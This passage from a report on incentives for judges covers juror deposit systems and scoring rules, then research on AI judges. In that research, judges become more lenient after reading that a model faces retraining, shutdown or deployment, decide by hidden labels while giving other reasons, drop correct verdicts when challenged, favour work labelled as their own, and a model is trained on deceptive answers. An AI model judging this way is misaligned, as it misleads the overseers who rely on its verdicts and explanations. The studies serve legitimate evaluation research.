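To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when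 the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

The results suggest that a weak judge may do better by checking whether answers fit together than by picking the one that sounds right. But in the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive. The proof shows that a model can't gain by deceiving on its own, but it doesn't cover several models deceiving together. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake without coordinating, and a shared mistake can help the expert predict the other answers as much as a shared truth can.

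### Jurors who put down a deposit

Some online courts already pay jurors according to how their votes compare with other people's, and make them risk their own money. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains that anonymous jurors who don't care who wins could otherwise collect a flat fee and vote at random.

Kleros handles disputes over contracts that run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In *Long Paper v1.0.0*, Lesaege, George and Ast (2020) imagine a French entrepreneur who thinks a Guatemalan programmer has built her a poor website. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's tokens, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of being drawn at random. The jurors read the evidence and vote, usually in secret, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for a different option lose part of their deposit,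 which those who voted for the winning option share along with the fees.

Suppose three jurors each risk £20 and the fees come to £30. If they split two to one, the juror in the minority loses £20 and the other two receive £25 each. Either side can appeal to a larger panel, and the last panel's ruling then determines who loses money.

The deposit gives jurors a stake in matching the final ruling, not in being right. Lesaege and colleagues hope the final ruling will be right because honesty is a focal point, meaning a choice people converge on without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling's example was two strangers who must meet in New York but can't arrange where or when. Many people would go to Grand Central Terminal at noon. Similarly, if the website plainly doesn't work, each juror can expect the others to notice and vote for the entrepreneur.

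Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, object that people seldom go to court over clear-cut cases. When the right answer is unclear, jurors may converge on a common prejudice, or on a habit such as splitting the difference. Jurors who expect the panel to get a case wrong do better by voting for the wrong answer too, much as English jurors could under attaint. Because a case may be appealed, jurors also have to predict the votes of people who haven't been chosen yet. This makes it harder to arrange the result, but a widespread prejudice is still easy to predict in strangers.

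Deposits don't always make jurors read the evidence. In Kleros's Humanity Court, which rules on who may join a list, "reject" wins about 85% of the time. A juror who always rejects without reading therefore earns the fee 85% of the time and loses the deposit the other 15%. To make this unprofitable, the deposit must be more than about 5.7 times the fee (0.85 ÷ 0.15). If one verdict won 95% of the time, the deposit would have to be more than 19 times the fee. Kleros's defenders argue in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* that lazy voting is likely to lose money on average, but that requires deposits large enough to deter careful jurors who dislike risk.

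### The Ukraine minerals bet

A system called UMA settles disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Anyone can propose how a bet should be settled, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. If the dispute escalates, owners of UMA's tokens vote on it, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. Voters are not drawn at random, and people with more tokens have more votes.

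In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The market paid out as "yes" though there was no official agreement, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). *Accord* (2026) attributes the result to a single actor with about 25% of the voting power. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome was not what its users had expected but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

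An outside bet can outweigh the penalty for a false vote. Suppose a token holder would lose £500 by voting with the minority, but would win £50,000 from a bet if the result is "yes". Voting "yes" to protect the bet is worth £50 if their vote has a 0.1% chance of changing the result, but £10,000 if it has a 20% chance. The penalty therefore deters small holders much more than large ones, who have the most power to change the result. If a large holder does force a false result, the people who voted for the truth pay the penalty. *SoK* (2025), a review of these markets, found that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes.

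Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 bets that UMA votes had settled. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the question, and every one of those voters voted in line with their bet. A Wall Street Journal investigation found voters with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five, according to The Defiant, so it is unclear how common the problem is. A matching vote doesn't prove dishonesty, because somebody who believes the answer is "yes" might both bet and vote that way. Courts disqualify judges with a stake in the result partly because outsiders can't tell an honest ruling from a self-interested one.

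Most UMA disputes are less dramatic. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 3,323 votes, 54% of which ended in a ruling that it was too early to settle the bet. Deposits probably reward the truth when anyone can check a date against the rules. When the answer is less obvious, they reward conformity, and a voter with enough votes and a large enough bet can ignore them. Kleros is less exposed to such voters than UMA because it draws jurors at random, although someone who deposits enough tokens can be drawn more than once for the same case.

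### When advice steers the decision

A trusted record of what happened may still not be enough if the judge's report affects what happens. Suppose the residents' association can afford one of two repairs to its boiler. Repair A works with probability 0.5 and repair B with probability 0.1. An engineer who knows this states a probability for each, and the association orders the repair with the higher stated probability. It then scores only the forecast for that repair, since it will never learn whether the other would have worked.

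If the engineer reports honestly, the association orders A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the engineer calls A hopeless and tells the truth about B, the association orders B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The engineer scores better with B because it almost always fails, so its result is easier to forecast. The engineer has no connection to either repair firm, but the scoring rule creates a stake in which option the association chooses, and lying to get the better score cuts the chance of a working boiler from 50% to 10%.

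*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with proving that this problem affects every scoring rule that treats the options alike, if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Bail advice has a similar problem. Suppose a court releases anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 40%, and an adviser thinks a defendant's risk is 30%. If the adviser reports 30%, the court releases the defendant and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.21. If the adviser reports 50% instead, the court jails the defendant, and nobody can show that the forecast was wrong.

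### Lotteries

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a fix that Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder found. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the chosen option's chance. For example, the association could order the engineer's favourite repair 90% of the time and the other one 10%.

| How the association chooses and scores | Expected penalty for honesty | Expected penalty for calling A hopeless |
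|---|---|---|
| Always orders the favourite | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Uses the lottery and divides by the chance of selection | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Dividing the penalty by the chance of selection cancels out the effect of the lottery, so the engineer's expected penalty is the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, whichever repair is the favourite. If the engineer is honest, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If the engineer calls A hopeless, it rises to 0.59, because the expected penalty for A doubles to 0.5 and the penalty for B stays at 0.09.

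To get this honesty, the association must sometimes order the worse repair, which lowers the overall chance of a working boiler from 50% to 46%. It could order the worse repair only 1% of the time, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make the payments erratic and the worst losses large. If the association ordered B on a 1% chance and B worked, the honest engineer's penalty would be 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81 points, or £40,500 at £500 a point.

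A bail court could randomly release a few defendants it would otherwise have jailed. It wouldn't need to randomly jail anyone who seemed safe, because only release shows whether a defendant was safe to release. But the court might then have to tell a victim that the attacker was free because of a lottery.

Organisers can sometimes avoid the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having advisers compete, so that one adviser's gain is another's loss. If two engineers are scored this way and both know that B will probably fail, neither gains by steering the association towards B, because doing so helps them equally. An association that only wants a recommendation could instead pay the engineer when the chosen repair works. The engineer would then recommend A, but would have no reason to state an honest probability.

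### Random audits

If someone can pay to find out the truth, whatever the verdict was, the organiser can check a random sample of cases. Suppose an inspector judges many boilers, and opening them all would cost too much. The engineers could open one in ten at random, and the association could pay £5,000 for each correct verdict on those boilers and nothing for the rest. Studying a boiler would still be worth £150 to the inspector on average, as it was when every correct verdict earned £500. If the bonus stayed at £500, it would be worth only £15.

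Once the verdicts are in, the association should choose which boilers to check without regard to the verdict on each one. If it opened up only the boilers it had replaced, it would have the same gap in its records as the bail court.

Audits can also give the two jurors a reason to abandon their pact. If they always say "guilty", they each earn £100 but are wrong half the time, while honest jurors earn £68 on average and are wrong 20% of the time. With a one in ten chance of an audit, a fine of more than about £1,070 for a wrong verdict would make honesty pay better than the pact, ignoring the effort of listening.

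This assumes that the auditor can find out whether the defendant was guilty. The best a criminal court could usually do is have another panel hear the evidence again, which would bring back the guessing that attaint encouraged.

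## Does having nothing at stake make an AI judge impartial?

Rewards can give judges new reasons to favour one side, as they did for the engineer who scored better by favouring the worse repair. A judge that can't gain or lose anything would seem to avoid this problem. The argument for trusting such a judge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge is partial only if the judge has an interest in which side wins.
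2. An AI judge has no such interest.
3. So an AI judge is impartial.

Albania's government seems to have followed this reasoning when it announced, as part of a campaign against corruption, that an AI system would be its minister for public procurement. Leibo and colleagues say this shows that the public sees powerful people as carrying a "baggage" of relationships and interests that AI systems lack. They add that an AI arbitrator could help when two parties can't find a human they both consider impartial. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen report that some judges and legal scholars hope language models will make rulings more objective by limiting judges' discretion, but Pruss and Allen think this promise is false.

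It is roughly true that present AI judges have nothing at stake in their verdicts, but that doesn't make them impartial. An outsider who dislikes landlords can be biased against one without having a stake in the case. Similarly, a scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has no interest in the reading, but the customer still overpays, as they would if the butcher pressed a thumb on it.

An AI judge could be biased even with nothing at stake. If it learned from thousands of rulings by judges who favoured landlords, it may favour them too. A few irrelevant words in the file might also change its verdict. AI judges therefore have to be tested for impartiality.

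### Models that ignored sympathy

The most favourable evidence comes from *Judge AI*, in which Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the human judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how the defendant was portrayed, much as law students had in the same experiment.

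Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by another AI model and edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

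They later tested newer models on a drier question, which state's law should apply to a car accident, using a case from Klerman and Spamann's experiment with 61 federal judges. Wyoming's courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's apply a looser standard, which the researchers took to favour the state where both people lived. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that GPT-5 followed the law every time. The other figures come from *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends.

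| Judge | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The newer experiment confirms that some models follow legal rules very consistently. But making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the human judges, so the experiment doesn't replicate the earlier contrast over sympathy. The judges' 52% may also understate how well they did, since a loose standard leaves room for discretion.

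These results are better evidence for AI judges than for the argument that having nothing at stake makes a judge impartial. None of the models in the table had anything at stake, yet their rates of following the law ranged from 50% to 100%. The 31 judges in the war crimes experiment also had nothing to gain from an imaginary appeal, but their sympathy still biased them.

Posner has a better explanation for why sympathy didn't sway GPT-4o. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, in which judges seldom admit that they felt sorry for somebody. If he is right, GPT-4o ignored sympathy because it learned from its training data that judges should. Posner doubts that this makes it a better judge, since he thinks a good judge sometimes departs from a strict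 rule to avoid a bad result. His explanation doesn't depend on that view of judging. It implies that a model may be much less reliable when its training data contain no warning against a particular bias.

### Closeness to the average judge

There is also some favourable evidence from criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence given by human judges, because nobody knew the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. According to the paper, this suggests that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately.

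Consistency is valuable in sentencing, but a sentence closer to the judges' average isn't always closer to the right one. Suppose three judges give a robber two, four and six years, and a model gives five. The model is one year from the judges' average of four, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. But if the right sentence was two years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of two. A model that had learned a bias most judges share would also look very accurate when measured against their average.

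### Telling the judge what happens next

Gupta and colleagues tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when they learn what those verdicts will cause. They collected 1,520 answers to questions from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test whether models give harmful answers, and MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The answers were split equally between good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and plainly harmful ones. Three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

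Each judge saw every answer under four sets of instructions. The neutral version told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short passage with one of these consequences:

- models with consistently low scores would be retrained;
- models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently shut down;
- models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

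The design called for three judges to assess 1,520 answers under each of four versions, making 18,240 judgements in total. Since the answers never changed, an impartial judge should have given the same verdicts each time.

The judges tended to become more lenient. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral instructions, but only 23.3% after reading about deployment. (An appendix attributes this fall to the shutdown warning, but the results tables put it under deployment and show a fall of only 2.3 points for shutdown.)

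Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks went in the lenient direction. That count includes comparisons in which nothing changed, such as refusals that a judge did not call unsafe under any instructions. Their full results give a slightly different total and are much less even.

| Benchmark | Fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts | Average change |
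|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

The leniency is clear on HarmBench but barely visible on WildGuard. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 became 12.5 points less likely to call a flawed answer unsafe after reading about deployment, but 11.3 points more likely to call a refusal unsafe after the shutdown warning.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, because a mistake could expose millions of people to an unsafe model. They suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them avoid conflict whenever an evaluation sounds important. The judges may instead have favoured the model under evaluation, since a lenient verdict would help it under all three messages. But the experiment had no control message of similar length about something harmless, so the extra words may have affected the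 verdicts more than the consequences they described.

The size of the changes also counts against the idea that the judges were weighing the consequences. On average across both safety benchmarks, "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.2 points with the retraining message, 1.3 with the shutdown message and 1.2 with the deployment message. A judge trying to protect the other model should have been most lenient when that model faced permanent shutdown.

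DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Gupta and colleagues searched that text for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgements, but they searched only for particular words and phrases, such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", and would have missed a remark that this was an important safety audit. Finding no matches at all is also surprising enough to warrant checking that the search worked, because the list included ordinary words like "production" and "consequence", which could easily come up when discussing a harmful answer.

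### Labels that change the verdict

Other researchers have found that AI judges also fail to mention simpler cues. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text an invented label, such as a claim that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the labels.

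| Judge and texts | Chose the first text when it was "new" and the second "old" | Chose the first text when it was "old" and the second "new" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Labels saying who wrote a text also affected the judges' choices. Both judges preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as AI-written, and texts labelled as AI-written to those labelled as coming from an unknown source. When the first factual answer was labelled as coming from an expert and the second from an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time, compared with 44% when the labels were reversed. The judges had to give a short reason for each choice, but they never mentioned a label.

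Preferring experts or recent answers is sometimes reasonable. A judge who can't check a medical claim may sensibly trust a specialist, and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. These reasons don't justify the same preference when the judge is comparing short stories. They also don't excuse a judge who decides by a label but gives the winner's clarity as the reason, because the losing side can't contest a reason it never hears.

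*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most models' explanations again left out the labels. On factual questions, however, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so a judge that discloses its use of a label may rely on it as much as one that doesn't. When judging stories, Gemma 3 never mentioned the dates and Qwen3 rarely did, but both still favoured the newer label.

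### Verdicts that change when challenged

An AI judge can also favour whoever speaks last. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick one answer from each of 100 pairs, then continued the conversation. Asking the same question again changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the researchers argued for the rejected answer, the models reversed 49% of their verdicts. Claiming that outside experts disagreed was the most effective challenge and reversed 74%.

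Many of these reversals were mistakes. The judges agreed with human preferences 67% of the time before the challenges, but only 48% of the time after the appeal to experts. They reported high confidence throughout, so their confidence did not predict which verdicts they would reverse.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's first verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but were no more likely in the end to choose the answer the researchers argued for. This implies they sometimes abandoned a verdict even when the challenge supported it. The judges may have reacted more to being questioned than to which answer the questioner supported.

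Either result is a problem if one party complains more than the other. Suppose an AI judge decides many boiler disputes and at first rules for landlords half the time. If landlords challenge every loss and residents never do, landlords will end up winning about 75% of cases at the higher reversal rate and 60% at the lower one. They get this advantage even though the judge gains nothing when they win. Human courts also let losers appeal, but they usually require a legal error and send the case to someone else.

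### Favouring its own work

Self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to prefer its own answers, is the bias that looks most like a stake in the result, but much of the evidence for it has a simpler explanation. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being better than the alternative and other models' wrong answers about 29%, leaving only 6 or 7 percentage points of self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. When the researchers repeated four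 earlier studies, a judge's general uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

Some self-preference remained, however. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that familiar wording didn't fully explain the bias, which was stronger when judges recognised an answer as their own, especially in programming tasks.

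*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that removed writing style from the work being judged. Ten recent models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. When nobody told the judges whose selections they were rating, most gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But this was largely because some models made better selections and two judges gave almost everything similar scores. Once the researchers allowed for both, the judges no longer favoured their own selections.

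Chae and colleagues then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others "another language model", often falsely. Selections with the first label scored about 0.4 points higher on average than those with the second, whoever had made them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. The labels named no particular model, so the judges can't have been responding to a rival's reputation.

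### A stake, or only bias?

None of these judges had a stake in the result as this report defines it. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the judge was in the position of a teacher who hears that a failing student will be expelled and decides to pass them. The teacher may be partial, but doesn't gain anything by it. (Promises and threats to the judge itself are a different test, and mostly concern effort.)

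The AI judges favoured work labelled "your own" over work labelled "another", although nothing depended on the scores, and a false label had as much effect as a true one. These labels come closer to a stake, because people often favour their own work when they have something to gain from it. But a stake should lose its influence once the judge has nothing left to gain, as it did for legislators whose sons became too old for the draft, and these judges had nothing to gain from the start. They may have picked up the habit from human writing, in which people often defend what is theirs.

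An AI judge with nothing at stake can still favour people who have a stake in its verdicts. A company that uses its own model to rank products gains if the model favours the company's products. A landlord who submits an engineer's report can describe the engineer as an expert, and a judge that gives this description too much weight will favour the landlord.

A stake and a learned bias need different remedies. Courts replace a judge who has a stake with one who doesn't. Replacing one AI judge with another may achieve little if both learned the same bias, and adding more judges with that bias to a panel won't cancel it out. It may help more to hide irrelevant labels, present the parties in both orders, and stop the losing side from arguing with the judge after the verdict.

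An AI judge is also easier to test than a human one. The mayor in *Tumey* could not have forgotten the case and tried it again without his $12 fee, but a residents' association could give an AI judge the same boiler file twice, changing only who wrote each report, and see whether the verdict changed. If it did, the association would still have to decide whether the change was justified, because authorship can be part of the evidence. A report from an engineer who works for the landlord may deserve less trust than the same report from an independent engineer.

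## Does having nothing at stake make an AI judge careless?

An AI judge may give the same verdict whoever wrote the engineer's report and still judge the report badly. A judge with no reason to favour either side may also have no reason to work hard. In the effort condition, *S* × *P* × *G* + *D* > *C*, *S* is zero for an AI judge without a stake. If the judge has no sense of duty, *D* is zero too, and even the slightest effort is not worth making. A human judge in that position would do as little work as possible before giving a verdict.

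But this reasoning assumes that effort is a burden to the judge. A juror who listens to four days of testimony gives up four days and gets tired. An AI judge that reads 400 pages instead of four gives up nothing, as far as anyone knows. If *C* is also zero, the condition compares zero with zero and doesn't predict whether the judge will study. An AI judge could then be diligent or careless, depending on how people train and run it.

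### Who pays for the effort

Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and each token takes some computation. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the more they write, the more computation they use. This is the closest an AI judge comes to studying a case. Training affects how much a model tends to reason. Whoever deploys the judge pays for the computation and can often limit how much reasoning it does.

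An AI's work can cost very little. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and copying out distorted text. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 82.5% of the time and cost less than 25 cents for twenty attempts at a task. A person with the same accuracy would have earned about $4 at a typical rate for online experiments.

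The models' mistakes didn't look like the result of boredom. Together they got every addition right but counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time, which Belotti and colleagues attribute to a known weakness in how such models count. People also tire as a session goes on, whereas the models' accuracy stayed flat. That was almost inevitable, because each attempt was a separate request and the model had no memory of the others.

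So the effort condition still applies, but to the deployer. A company that uses a model to grade a million answers pays for every token, and can save money by turning off the model's reasoning. If wrong grades cost the company nothing, it has as little reason to pay for careful grading as the flat-fee outsider has to read the boiler file.

### What extra reasoning buys

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges, with and without written reasoning, to measure what a deployer loses by switching the reasoning off. Each judge picked the better of two answers and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last column, the model did not reason but had a written list of criteria for the kind of question being judged.

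| Kind of question | No reasoning | Reasoning | Criteria, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Difficult chat | 60% | 79% | 69% |
| Safety | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| Maths, code and logic | 77% | 96% | 79% |

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Seven worked examples, given in place of reasoning, raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much. Reasoning also made verdicts steadier. When the researchers added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the judge kept its verdict 92% of the time with reasoning and 87% without it.

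On safety questions, however, the criteria helped more than the reasoning. Whether a model should have refused a request depends partly on a policy, and a judge who doesn't know the policy can't work it out by thinking harder. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, gained almost nothing on safety or difficult chat, where it did slightly worse than a coin toss either way. The students in Nairobi had a similar problem when a large bonus made them spend longer on puzzles they were approaching the wrong way. All three models were small by current standards, so the gains may differ for leading models.

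### Promising a reward

A deployer can't pay a model but can falsely promise it money. After a social media post suggested that ChatGPT gave better answers when users offered it a tip, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promises of $1 to $1,000 on ChatGPT and Llama 2.

Belotti and colleagues tried the same thing on much newer models. The 23 models were right 68.6% of the time when the prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer, and 68.1% of the time when it said there was no payment. Telling the models they were human participants made no difference. Each version of the prompt produced 3,680 answers, enough to rule out an average benefit of more than about 3 percentage points.

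A reasoning model can write a longer or shorter argument before it answers, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes the computation for each request. The experimenters had already set effort to "high" on the models that allow it, which left those models less room to try harder.

Prompts can make models do less. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o, various tasks with a sentence added before each one. Some sentences promised $1,000, threatened punishment or appealed to a sense of purpose. Others called the task meaningless or too hard to be worth trying. The models rated their own motivation from 0 to 100, giving higher ratings after the encouraging sentences and much lower ones after the discouraging ones. The encouragement did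 not reliably improve their work. But when the prompt called the task meaningless, all the models wrote shorter answers, which an AI judge rated as worse and less diligent.

The models had nothing to gain from the $1,000 or from slacking, so a stake doesn't explain these results. They may have been following a pattern in human writing, where people who think a job is pointless do it badly. If so, deployers should be careful how they describe the work. An AI judge told that a human will make the real decision might do a worse job, as the US Supreme Court feared the jurors would in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*.

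Praise seems to change a model's style more than its accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a 20-billion-parameter model hedged 13% to 17% of its answers to maths questions when the prompt praised caution, and 4% when it praised confidence. When allowed more reasoning, the model got 19 of 24 questions right with the first prompt and 16 with the second, but the scores were equal when it was allowed less. Twenty-four questions are too few to show that praise for caution makes a model more accurate.

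Threatening to deduct points doesn't make models cautious either. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned none, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which they varied from 1 to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time loses an average of about nine points per question, while one that always says "I don't know" loses nothing.

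### Judging as a betting game

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested a more elaborate pretend stake. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three other models predicted which answers would be correct. In half the runs, they only made predictions. In the other half, they started with a million imaginary coins and also bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. After every 25 questions, the models were told which of their predictions were right.

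The betting models were right 81.5% of the time and the others 79.1%. With nine runs of each kind, a difference that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.089). The betting models improved more, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while the others went from 79% to 82%, but part of that improvement only made up for a worse start.

The size of the bets was more informative.

| Coins bet | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
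|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 up to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 and over | 170 | 99% |

A deployer could use numbers like these to decide which verdicts to check. It's unclear whether betting coins made the numbers more useful, because no group of models just stated a probability for comparison. The models also weren't playing to win the most coins. In the first round, they would have earned the most on average by betting the maximum on the ten or so surest predictions and one coin on each of the others, but they spread their coins more evenly. They may have been avoiding risk, or they may have used the bets to express how confident they were.

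Real bets don't guarantee careful judgement. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for recording how agents reason, ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on World Cup matches on Polymarket. According to the company, 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to fit their own stated probabilities. It also faults the agents for placing 24% of bets against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. That is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a team with a 40% chance of winning is worth backing if the market prices it at 25%.

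### Training judges on their scores

Unlike a promise in a prompt, training changes a model's parameters. To train a judge by reward, developers need an answer key, and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial one for its 22,000 pairs of answers. For maths problems, the worse answer was the one that reached the wrong result. For ordinary user requests, a model garbled the request and answered the garbled version, and that answer counted as the worse one. The judge wrote out its reasoning and picked a winner. To discourage position bias, the judge earned one of its rewards only if it picked the better answer in both orders.

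On JudgeBench, a hard test, training raised the share of answer pairs that a 70-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 48.6% to 60.0%. On another benchmark, the judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% when there was a correct answer to find, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% at predicting which answer people preferred. An 8-billion-parameter judge improved by about 4 points on both tasks, so training can also help where answers can't be checked.

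A reward for correct answers alone has the same flaw as the inspector's £500 bonus, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore trained a model to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer, *q*. They added the Brier penalty to the usual reward:

reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²,

where *r* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

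Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. The model does best by honestly reporting *q* = *p*, which leaves an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and honestly reporting how likely that is. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could give an absurd answer, report zero confidence and lose no points. The engineer who called repair A hopeless exploited the same weakness.

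The logarithmic penalty doesn't work here. A model that gives its best answer and truthfully reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule must be bounded, as the Brier score is, for developers to add it safely to a reward for correctness.

They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

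| Training reward | Correct | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | The same gap on unfamiliar kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a confidence gap of 37 points, as would happen if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. The Brier penalty almost closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions a gap of 21 points remained, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the confidence of a judge trained on one kind of case will match its accuracy on another.

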